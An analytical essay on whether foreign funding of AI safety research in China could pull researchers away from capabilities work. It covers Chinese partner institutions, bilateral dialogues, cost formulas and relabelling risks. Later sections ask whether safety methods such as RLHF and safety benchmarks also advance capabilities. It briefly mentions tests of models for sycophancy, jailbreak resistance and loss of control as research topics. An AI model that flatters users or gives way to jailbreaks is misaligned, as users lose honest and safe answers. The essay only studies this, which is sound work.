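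In September 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, scientists from both sides called for global funds, though not for a joint institute. The funds would support independent research on AI safety and on ways of verifying that developers keep their promises, and would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research. This is probably the closest that prominent Chinese scientists have come to endorsing foreign funding for safety research in China, but they had in mind an international fund with many countries and donors contributing, and their aim was to increase safety research.

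### Possible partners in China

A foreign funder needs a partner in China. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions. At the time of their study, it did not test models itself, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of existing organisations. In China's case, this meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. CnAISDA's leaders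 say that the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear.

CnAISDA is therefore a sensible partner for a conference but a poor one for a research contract. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese cabinet. They can provide access that most foreigners lack. A foundation that wanted to fund experiments would have to approach the member organisations individually.

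Three members test AI models for safety: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. Some of the tests resemble Western ones, such as checking whether a model would help someone make a dangerous chemical, while others check for answers that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and also does business with the military industry, so a Western donor would have trouble explaining a payment to it at home.

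For technical research, the Shanghai laboratory is perhaps the strongest candidate. In July 2025 it published a plan for managing the risks of advanced AI and results from its own tests, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, he suggested that countries find ways to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. That would give foreign scientists a practical reason to work with the laboratory on common methods.

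The laboratory also builds large models, so it is one of the few places where a safety grant might move a researcher out of capabilities work without a change of employer. But a team that both trains and tests models could easily relabel much of its ordinary testing as safety research, and a foreign donor would have little chance of finding out what the grant had changed.

Its partner in the July 2025 work was Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that studies AI safety and helps run dialogues with foreigners. It also tests leading models and publishes the results. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of human control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. If that is right, a donor who wants to fund work that would not otherwise happen might do more good by paying for research on loss of control than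 on misuse, which Chinese developers already seem to be working on.

The companies that employ many of the best engineers are harder to reach through these institutions. In 2025 CnAISDA reissued a set of Chinese developers' safety commitments, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. AI Frontiers notes that none of the Chinese companies that made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Still, some companies are spending more of their own money on safety. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. A foreign grant to such a company might only pay for people it was about to hire.

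### Meetings between scientists

The contact that advocates hope for already exists on a small scale. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in 2023, with later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The first meeting produced the scientists' joint statement on safety budgets. Private donors fund much of this activity, and the scientists choose the subjects. The main results are public statements that nobody has to take responsibility for.

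Many of the same people turn up repeatedly. Andrew Yao has helped to convene the Dialogues, and Fu Ying has taken part for years in another series of talks, on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Those talks have produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because negotiators who mean different things by "control" or "autonomous" can wrongly believe they agree.

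The meetings bring together a small circle of people who know one another well, which is good for trust. But most of them were worried about AI before they came, so the meetings do little for additionality or diversion. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA grew out of years of effort by Chinese experts who took part in the international discussion, and they suspect that this group has affected how China's leaders think about AI risk. If so, a few inexpensive conferences may have done more for safety in China than a much larger sum spent on salaries could have, though it is impossible to say how much of the change the conferences caused.

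Such contact has also survived bad relations between the governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a competition essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during the second Trump administration, even as policy cooperation broke down. Most of its examples are dialogues, shared vocabulary and risk assessments, which need neither large computers nor technology transfer, so their survival does not show that a programme to fund experiments on advanced models would have been equally welcome.

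Funders can also support individuals who work between the two countries. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, has offered fellowships to doctoral students who study US-China AI governance. The fellowships help train people who understand both sides, but they do not fund technical research in Chinese laboratories. Longer exchanges, such as a year at a British or American laboratory for an engineer from Shanghai, would come closer to moving researchers from capabilities work to safety, but would raise harder questions about what the visitor might learn.

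### Talks between the governments

The American and Chinese governments have also discussed AI safety. According to Fudan University, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Direct engagement then stopped for two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked it among the visit's three most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

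After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

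The reported results of these meetings are further talks, an incident channel and some broad principles, but no fund for joint research. The incident channel could still help people who want such a fund, because officials who have to explain an accident to each other will need common ways of measuring what went wrong, and researchers could develop these together.

It is doubtful that the talks will get that far. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a guide to the planned dialogue, argues that, besides the support of its president, each side needs agencies that can test models, decide what counts as dangerous and make sure that other departments follow through. Without them, it argues, the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends narrow talks combined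 with the greatest possible pressure through export controls. An American government that followed this advice might welcome an incident channel but would be unlikely to pay for a joint laboratory.

Joint research can take a long time to arrange even when both sides want it. The Moscow centre took about two years to start funding projects, although the governments behind it had already decided which scientists to pay and roughly what for.

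## Would the money reduce capabilities work?

No existing programme is designed to reduce capabilities work in China, and nobody has measured whether a grant could do it. The effect depends largely on who gets the money. Suppose a foreign foundation pays three people to do safety research for a year.

If an engineer at a Beijing company that trains large models resigns to take the grant, the company loses only the part of her year's work that it cannot get from someone else.

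If a professor at Tsinghua University used a grant to hire a new doctoral student, while he and his other students carried on as before, no capabilities project would lose anyone. The new student might otherwise have joined an AI company, but the company would hire another graduate instead. The grant could even help the company later, since a few years of studying how large models fail is good preparation for a job building them.

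A foundation might fund a researcher in Shanghai who already tests models for dangerous behaviour. The researcher would continue the same work, with the foundation paying a salary that someone else paid before, so the grant would not draw this researcher away from capabilities work.

Only the engineer's grant draws someone away from capabilities work. The professor's grant adds to safety research, but the tester's does so only if her old funder spends the savings on more of it. A real programme would probably attract all three kinds of people, but few engineers unless it went looking for them, because academics and safety researchers know how to apply for grants and have the least to give up.

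### Counting researcher-years

The head count used earlier treats a scientist who gives a project fifty days a year like one who gives it the whole year, and it leaves out the cost. A better unit is the researcher-year, meaning one person's work for one year:

- diverted researcher-years = (budget ÷ cost per researcher-year) × *c* × *t* × (1 − *r*)

As before, *c* is the share of funded researchers who would have done capabilities work, and *t* is the share of their working time they actually move to the new project. The replacement rate, *r*, is now the share of the lost capabilities work that other people make up. The cost per researcher-year is what the foundation pays to keep one researcher in the programme for a year, even if they spend half the week on something else.

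In an example with invented numbers, a foundation spends $100 million at $100,000 per researcher-year, enough for 1,000 researcher-years. If 40 percent of the researchers would otherwise have done capabilities work, 400 of those researcher-years count. If they give the project only half their time, the number falls to 200. If employers then make up 70 percent of the loss, the foundation has diverted 60 researcher-years from capabilities work, at about $1.7 million each.

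The estimate for added safety research is much better. If 30 percent of the safety work would have happened anyway, the same money adds 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 350 researcher-years of safety research, at about $286,000 each. This estimate does not depend on whether employers replace the researchers who leave capabilities work.

The diversion formula multiplies its terms, so halving any one of them (for replacement, the term is 1 − *r*) halves the result. But some terms are much more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others at their values in the example. The ranges are invented, like the numbers in the example.

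| Input | Unfavourable value | Researcher-years diverted | Favourable value | Researcher-years diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per researcher-year | $1 million | 6 | $50,000 | 120 |
| Share who would have done capabilities work | 10% | 15 | 90% | 135 |
| Share of time bought | 25% | 30 | 100% | 120 |
| Replacement rate | 95% | 10 | 30% | 140 |

Cost and replacement can undermine the plan most. The foundation learns the cost before it signs a contract, but it may never learn the replacement rate, which depends on hiring decisions that companies have no reason to discuss with a foreign charity. The share of time is the easiest to fix, because a contract can require the researcher to resign from the old job. The Moscow centre's contracts never required this.

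Funding the researchers most likely to do capabilities work helps less than one might expect, because they also cost more. Suppose the foundation funds only company engineers who would all have done capabilities work and now work full time on safety, at $400,000 a year each. The $100 million then buys 250 researcher-years and, at the same replacement rate, reduces capabilities work by 75 researcher-years. The higher cost offsets nearly all the gain from better targeting.

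### The price of a change of subject

DeepSeek's job advertisements in early 2025 offered deep-learning researchers between 80,000 and 110,000 yuan a month, paid fourteen times a year, or roughly $155,000 to $215,000 annually. A grant would have to match that salary and also cover overheads, computing power and some compensation for the risk of leaving a good job for a temporary one. The most sought-after people would want far more. At $200,000 per researcher-year, the budget in the example would divert 30 researcher-years instead of 60.

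There is direct evidence on what it takes to get academics to change subject, though it comes from American medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets many applicants propose their own projects, but it also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics it chooses, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these competitions to estimate how much money scientists want in return for changing direction. It examines how scientists' decisions to enter depended on the funds on offer and on how closely their earlier work resembled the topic. If scientists from distant fields apply only when there is a lot of money, their choices show roughly how much they dislike the move.

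Scientists strongly dislike changing the direction of their research. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), a shorter account of the study, puts the price of a 30 percent change in a scientist's research at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Changes of that size are common in the data. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reported that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

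The $4 million is an expected value, so on the simplest reading, a scientist who thinks she has a one in four chance of winning would need a prize of $16 million to enter. A foundation that approached her directly with a firm offer could pay only $4 million, which is an argument for approaching people rather than holding an open competition.

An NIH grant pays for a laboratory as well as its head, so the $4 million should not be compared directly with a $100,000 salary. With $100 million, a foundation could change the direction of 25 laboratory heads. If each brought along a team of ten for four years, the total would be 1,000 researcher-years, the same as in the invented example. But the research would have moved by only 30 percent on Myers's scale, and nobody knows how much of a capabilities laboratory's work would continue after a change of that size.

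The change is also temporary. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A foundation that hoped to slow Chinese AI for a decade would have to keep paying for a decade, or find scientists who came to prefer the new subject.

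Myers also found that the targeted competitions seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than make up for the higher cost. That is encouraging for a foundation that mainly wants good safety research. But the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that the scientists most willing to enter were those who had to change least. By the same logic, a call for safety proposals in China would appeal most to people who already do something close to safety research. That wouldn't hurt the quality of the research, but it would make the funding less effective at drawing researchers away from capabilities work.

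Myers's figures are more relevant to the university groups that do most of China's published safety research than to an engineer at ByteDance. An American professor chooses her own subject and gives up her plans when she changes it. An engineer's employer largely decides what she works on, and she may change subjects whenever she changes jobs. Her salary is probably a better guide than the NIH data to how much it would cost to get her to switch.

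Even when researchers do move, they tend to do worse work at first. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed millions of papers and patents, measuring how far researchers had moved from their previous work by how much their sources had changed. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. This held across fields and career stages, for productive and unproductive researchers, and with or without funding. It also held during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists had strong reasons to change subject and the world badly wanted their results. The penalty has grown over the decades.

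The engineer whose departure would most hurt a Chinese company may thus produce mediocre safety research. This would matter to a foundation that had counted her as one full researcher-year of additional safety work, though not to one that cared only about diversion. She may lose less than average, however, if her new work is close to her old work. Testing large models for deception uses much of the same knowledge as training them, whereas an engineer who moves to mathematical theories of agency starts almost from nothing.

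Hiring students avoids the loss of an established career, but students can still be penalised for changing discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes are less likely to get in if they change discipline. Those who do enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission. A foundation could therefore help the professor's new student by paying an established safety researcher to supervise and vouch for newcomers. A computer science student who chooses safety stays within computer science and may face little penalty, so the finding matters more for the physicists and economists whom funders like to recruit.

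### Who does the work instead

Chinese companies have many people to choose from when an engineer leaves. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, and that Peking and Tsinghua universities top the ranking of their workplaces. A company that lost ten engineers could recruit replacements from those universities, returning emigrants or competitors.

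If DeepSeek replaces an engineer with one from Alibaba, the vacancy moves to Alibaba, which may hire from a smaller company, and so on until a company hires a new graduate or leaves the post empty. The replacement rate that matters is the one for the whole country. A foundation that watched only DeepSeek might conclude that its grant had achieved nothing, when it had left a less famous company short an engineer. It also matters which company that was, because the loss is smaller if that company was years behind.

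The replacement may also be less skilled than the person who left. Training a very large model takes knowledge that few people have, such as what to do when a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong halfway through. A company might fill such a post in a month and still need a year to recover the skill. The formula therefore counts work rather than posts. The scarcity of this knowledge also suggests that diversion would be most effective among a small number of senior engineers, whom companies would pay the most to keep.

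Other companies might continue their capabilities work regardless. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, considered nearly the same question in a September 2026 blog post, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips, and expects AI to take over the work. He continues anyway because, he says, if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models "would develop all the same" and end his career just as surely.

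Liu is describing his own feelings about a race, and he may underestimate his effect on it. Even if every engineer believes that his own work makes no difference, laboratories can't build models without engineers. But Liu's argument does count against grants to a few individuals. Moving the twenty researchers in the Beijing example to safety work might slow one laboratory a little, but the leading Chinese model that year came from a different laboratory.

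A shortage of chips makes the departure of an engineer matter less again. Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones, so their engineers compete for time on the machines, and when one leaves, the others get her share. To see the size of the effect, assume that a laboratory's progress follows a rule that economists often use for factories, with invented exponents:

- progress = researchers^0.4 × computing power^0.6

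If the laboratory loses 5 percent of its researchers and keeps all its chips, its progress falls by about 2 percent. The true exponents on researchers and chips are unknown, and progress could fall far more if the researchers who leave are the ones who know how to save computing power. But for ordinary staff, a count of diverted researcher-years probably overstates the effect on the capabilities of Chinese models.

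### Buying researchers out

Some people on internet forums would rather pay capabilities researchers directly to do something else. The clearest example is the post *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, which proposes offering a thousand leading researchers a million dollars each to work on alignment for three months. The offer was meant mainly to change their minds, but it can also be assessed as a way to draw them away from capabilities work.

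A thousand people working for three months is 250 researcher-years. The offer costs $1 billion before the additional prize, or $4 million per researcher-year, which is forty times the price in the invented example. Companies would probably not replace people who were coming back after three months, so the replacement rate might be close to zero. But the researchers would return to the same projects, so much of the work would be delayed rather than lost. To keep them away for longer, the foundation would have to pay for years, and the companies would then start hiring replacements.

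A simpler buy-out would pay researchers who promise to stay out of capabilities work and ask for no research in return. The foundation would not have to judge safety research that the recipients had little interest in doing. But this buy-out would give up additionality entirely, and someone would have to check for years that the researchers were not advising a start-up. The payments would also be hard to present as science to anyone in China.

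Either version gives the company a reason to raise its own offer. If an engineer earns $200,000 a year and her employer values her work at $1 million, the employer can keep outbidding the foundation until her salary approaches $1 million. The foundation loses even if it gives up early, because it has helped the engineer get a raise and shown others in the industry how to ask for one.

Higher pay would attract more people to capabilities work, and some might enter it to be bought out. Let *e* be the researcher-years of capabilities work added by people who enter the field because of the offers, per researcher-year the foundation buys out. The last term of the diversion formula then becomes (1 − *r* − *e*). With a replacement rate of 70 percent, the programme stops reducing capabilities work when *e* reaches 0.3, and increases it above that. For example, if ten researchers leave, their employers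 replace seven, and three students choose capabilities research because they heard about the money, the field is as large as before.

The foundation could limit this by paying only people who had worked in capabilities research before it announced the scheme. Soros's emergency grants were also based on past work, since scientists qualified with papers they had already published. The rule works well once, but if the foundation seemed likely to repeat the offer, students would have a reason to go into capabilities research to qualify for the next round.

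Some researchers would refuse any sum a foundation could afford. Liu believes that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. In his view, a DeepSeek engineer who stopped work would be helping American companies control the technology. He might react badly to a safety grant from abroad, particularly one from a fund such as the Alignment Project, which both companies support. The surveys of Soviet scientists offer little guidance here, because donors were asking those scientists not to help Iran, rather than to let America win.

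### Safety research that China already does

The share of the safety research that would have happened without the foreign money changes from year to year, because Chinese safety research is growing quickly. In the spring of 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, and 11 key research groups. The monthly count had risen to about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which summarizes the report Concordia published in July. The number of key groups had reached 28, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

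Output has nearly quadrupled in two years. Monthly counts fluctuate, partly because researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, but deadlines can't explain an increase that large. The figures don't measure quality or how many people work on safety full time. They do suggest that, compared with two years ago, a foundation should expect a larger share of its grants to pay for work that would have happened anyway. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) finds that it is increasingly hard for China's AI industry to treat safety as a sideshow, which is consistent with this.

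The growth may be uneven across subjects. In 2024 Concordia AI found plenty of Chinese research on robustness (how well models withstand unusual inputs and attempts to trick them) but less on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). A grant for interpretability would probably have added more that year than one for robustness.

Money for this research is much harder to trace than papers. *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports on the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main source of grants for basic science. The foundation's nearly 70,000 projects in 2026 cover all of basic science, and the total does not show how many concern AI safety. EconoTimes cites an estimate that charitable donors in China gave 14.6 billion yuan, about $2 billion, to scientific research in 2023, also without a separate figure for AI safety.

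The little evidence available suggests that the money goes to established institutions. In an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quoted by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He blames a lack of philanthropy and full-time jobs, and notes that companies selling safety services depend on finding customers willing to pay. A young researcher who wants to work on loss of control but has no university post may have to do something else.

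Foreign money can displace domestic money. For example, a laboratory might plan to spend $10 million of its own money on safety. If a foreign foundation then gave it $2 million for safety research, the laboratory could cut its own safety budget to $8.5 million and spend the other $1.5 million on training models. An audit would find no breach of contract, because the whole grant went to safety. But total safety spending would have risen by only $500,000, while capabilities spending would have risen by $1.5 million.

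The programme in the earlier example diverts so little work per dollar that freeing even a small amount of domestic money for capabilities work would cancel its effect. The foundation spent $100 million and diverted 60 researcher-years, which a laboratory could replace for $6 million at $100,000 each. If 6 percent of the foreign money freed an equal amount of domestic money for capabilities work, capabilities research would be no smaller than before, and at 10 percent it would be 40 researcher-years larger. This assumes that a laboratory with more money can hire more people at the same cost, which may not be true in the short run.

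How much of the money leaked into capabilities work would depend on who received it. A company such as ByteDance divides one budget between safety and everything else each year, so a grant to its safety department would let it move nearly the same amount of its own money to its models. The risk is lower at a university. If a foreign grant means that a Tsinghua professor no longer needs one from the Natural Science Foundation, the state money goes to the next applicant, who quite likely works in another field, such as chemistry. Funding independent researchers who have no domestic grants is probably the surest way to add safety research, because there is no domestic money to free up, but it would take almost nobody away from capabilities work. Grants to companies could draw researchers away, but companies are also best placed to cancel that effect by shifting their own money into capabilities.

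### Old projects with new titles

Applicants can also exploit the foundation without moving money around, by relabeling work they already do as safety research. The application can still be truthful, since a developer can fairly call its routine checks of a new model an evaluation of frontier risk.

In China, AI "safety" can include keeping a chatbot from saying things the government dislikes. Concordia AI separates such content controls from tests for dangers like chemical weapons and power-seeking by AI systems, and noted in 2024 that Chinese evaluators were paying more attention to the latter. A foreign donor would need to make the same distinction in its contracts, or it might end up funding better censorship.

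If a fifth of the researchers in the invented example only relabelled their projects but were otherwise like the rest, additional safety research would fall from 350 researcher-years to 280 and diversion from 60 to 48. The real loss could be larger, because relabellers apply first. They already have the staff, the data and some of the results, while someone changing direction must write a proposal in an unfamiliar subject. Myers found that scientists prefer funding calls close to their existing work. This preference is partly innocent, but it also leads researchers to apply for money for projects they would have done anyway.

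A careful reviewer could compare each proposal with the applicant's recent papers. A close resemblance suggests that the applicant has relabelled existing work as safety research, while too little suggests a beginner, and the pivot penalty gives reason to expect weaker work from beginners. Reviewers would therefore have to choose between probably good work that would have gone ahead anyway and new but riskier work.

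Funders would also have to tell good safety proposals from bad ones, which is difficult even for specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this by having them choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would average 50 percent, and with so few pairs it would reach 60 percent about one time in twenty-five. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

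Humans would agree with the experts' labels an estimated 77 percent of the time, which is clearly better, but a competent person would still disagree on nearly one pair in four. A foundation that received eight hundred applications, as the Alignment Project did, could not safely leave the first sorting to a model. It would need many specialists who read Chinese research and know which projects a laboratory would have done without the grant. Donors also want to know whether the research will turn out to be useful, and agreement with experts is only a stand-in for that.

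A lottery would let the foundation measure relabelling without relying on anyone's judgement of the proposals. The foundation could take the applications it found about equally good, fund a random half of them, and follow both groups of applicants for several years. If most of the unfunded applicants did the same safety research with other money, the grants would have added little. If many of them kept doing capabilities work while the funded applicants stopped, the foundation would have its first real evidence of diversion. This is close to how Ganguli studied the Soros grants and Myers studied the NIH, but a lottery would make the comparison cleaner. It would still miss replacement, because the foundation would be tracking the researchers who left capabilities jobs and not whether someone else filled those jobs.

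### When AI systems do the research

All of these calculations assume that people do the research. Liu expected that within six months or a year AI would write kernels as well as he could. He expected to keep his job by becoming a "mecha pilot", someone who steers AI agents that do the programming. If he is right about kernels, a foundation that hired him away in 2027 would be removing a skill that DeepSeek could by then get from software.

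The laboratory in the earlier example lost 5 percent of its researchers and about 2 percent of its progress. If AI agents did half of the research work and kept working after those people left, the laboratory would lose only 2.5 percent of its research work and about 1 percent of its progress. As the agents' share of the work grows, the effect of hiring away a human researcher approaches zero.

But agents may not carry on by themselves. If each agent needs a person to choose its tasks and check its results, every engineer who leaves also leaves a team of agents idle, and the loss is back at 2 percent. Engineers might even become more valuable for a while, since a few good ones would direct a great deal of work. Companies would pay them more, and a foundation that could afford twenty engineers in 2026 might be able to afford only two. The foundation would also have less time to see results,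 because a skill can lose its value within a year, well before a three-year grant ends.

Automation makes it easier for a grant to produce safety research that would not otherwise happen. A small group with no staff to spare could use the money to run AI agents on safety problems, without anyone having to change careers or learn a new subject. Someone would still have to decide which problems were worth working on, since the TASTE results suggest that models cannot yet do this well. But the same agents on the same chips could do capabilities research as soon as someone changed their instructions, and could return to safety work before the next quarterly report. A donor would need to see records of what the agents had run to detect this, which is harder than finding out which researchers have resigned from which companies.

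A foundation that still wanted diversion might do better to pay for computing time than for researchers. While it rented a Chinese laboratory's chips for safety experiments, the laboratory could not use them to train its models. Under the same invented exponents, losing 5 percent of its computing power would slow the laboratory by about 3 percent. Chips would also be harder to replace than staff, since a company that can hire a new engineer in a month may wait much longer for advanced chips while export controls restrict their sale. Knowing this, the laboratory would presumably set the rent high enough to gain more from the money than it lost from the idle projects.

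## Can safety research be kept apart from capabilities research?

Suppose the foundation succeeds, and twenty engineers in Beijing leave capabilities work for three years of safety research. They could still speed up capabilities progress. Other people might use their results to build stronger models, and the engineers might return to their old laboratory more useful to it than when they left. A funder has some control over the results because it can choose subjects that are of little use for building stronger models, but it has much less control over what the engineers learn.

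### How a safety method made chatbots usable

Safety research can advance capabilities in two ways. A safety method may directly improve what a model can do, as when training it to follow safety instructions also makes it better at following other instructions. Or the method may make the model easier to sell without changing its abilities. A chatbot that no longer insults its users earns more, and the company can spend the money on a larger model. Tests of the model would detect only the direct effect.

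Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably had both effects. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it good at answering questions. If someone types a question, the model may continue with five more, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Developers usually correct this in four steps.

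1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people say which they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Two answers with equal scores have an even chance, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73 percent of the time.
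4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Training a model on people's comparisons of its answers is attractive for safety because people can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write down rules for it. But they also prefer answers that are correct, clear and to the point, so the same training makes the model a better assistant.

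Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at the American company OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and he describes its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw it as a first step towards the harder problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Many researchers at the time thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. An OpenAI team finished its first project with language models in 2019. After a follow-up made the method look ready for commercial use, some of the team began putting it into products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than any earlier consumer application.

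### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano thinks the work on RLHF did more good than harm. He argues that researchers can't easily study how RLHF might fail until somebody has built it, and that several more ambitious safety proposals use the same ingredients. He also doubts that the work advanced capabilities much, because he thinks training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF once they needed it. Safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up capabilities, so he expects their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress.

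He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

One commenter thought this far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of that to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than the public had seen. The commenter explained that he put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion only 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano then found $10 billion plausible for ChatGPT as a whole. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release very advanced AI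 would arrive one to four weeks later, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

The evidence on how much of this was due to RLHF is weak. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and then a similar one trained with RLHF, and Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. But the newer model may also have differed in other ways. The commenter instead cited an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for its hostile replies. Outsiders believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the commenter considered it unsellable. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly.

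Another commenter argued that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference to safety either, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that research mostly matters by making things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right, but a foundation would have to apply that reasoning to both the benefits and the harms of its grants. If a grant brings a safety method forward by a year, it also brings forward the method's effect on capabilities by a year, so the foundation can't take credit for the method and dismiss that effect as something that would have happened anyway.

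A grant in Beijing would also change who benefits first from the research. OpenAI's researchers had to build much of the software for training large language models this way, so OpenAI had a working system, and people who understood it, before almost anyone else. A Chinese laboratory that hosted foreign-funded research on training methods would get a similar head start, even if its contract required it to publish everything.

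### Tests of safety that measure capability

RLHF is only one case. To find out how often safety and capability go together, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared the results of common safety tests with a general measure of capability. They gave 26 chat models twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test results along which the models differ most:

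- capabilities score of a model = *w*₁ × (result on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (result on test 12)

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. A higher result on a safety test always means a safer model.

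| Safety test | What a high result means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
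| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks people have written to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA was much like another capability test. A company could improve its result on such a test by training a larger model, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they note that researchers applying for grants are also tempted to relabel capability gains as safety progress.

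The choice of measure can matter more than the subject. Calibration, for instance, means that a model which is 70 percent sure of its answers is right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, although plain calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is mathematical:

- Brier score = squared calibration error + a term that shrinks as the model's answers become more accurate

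A laboratory can improve (lower) a model's Brier score without bringing the model's stated confidence any closer to how often it is right. A foundation paying for calibration research would therefore need to specify the measure in the contract. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments about which test scores would rise with capability were often wrong, so a funder should not rely on the name of a research topic to judge whether the work is separate from capabilities research.

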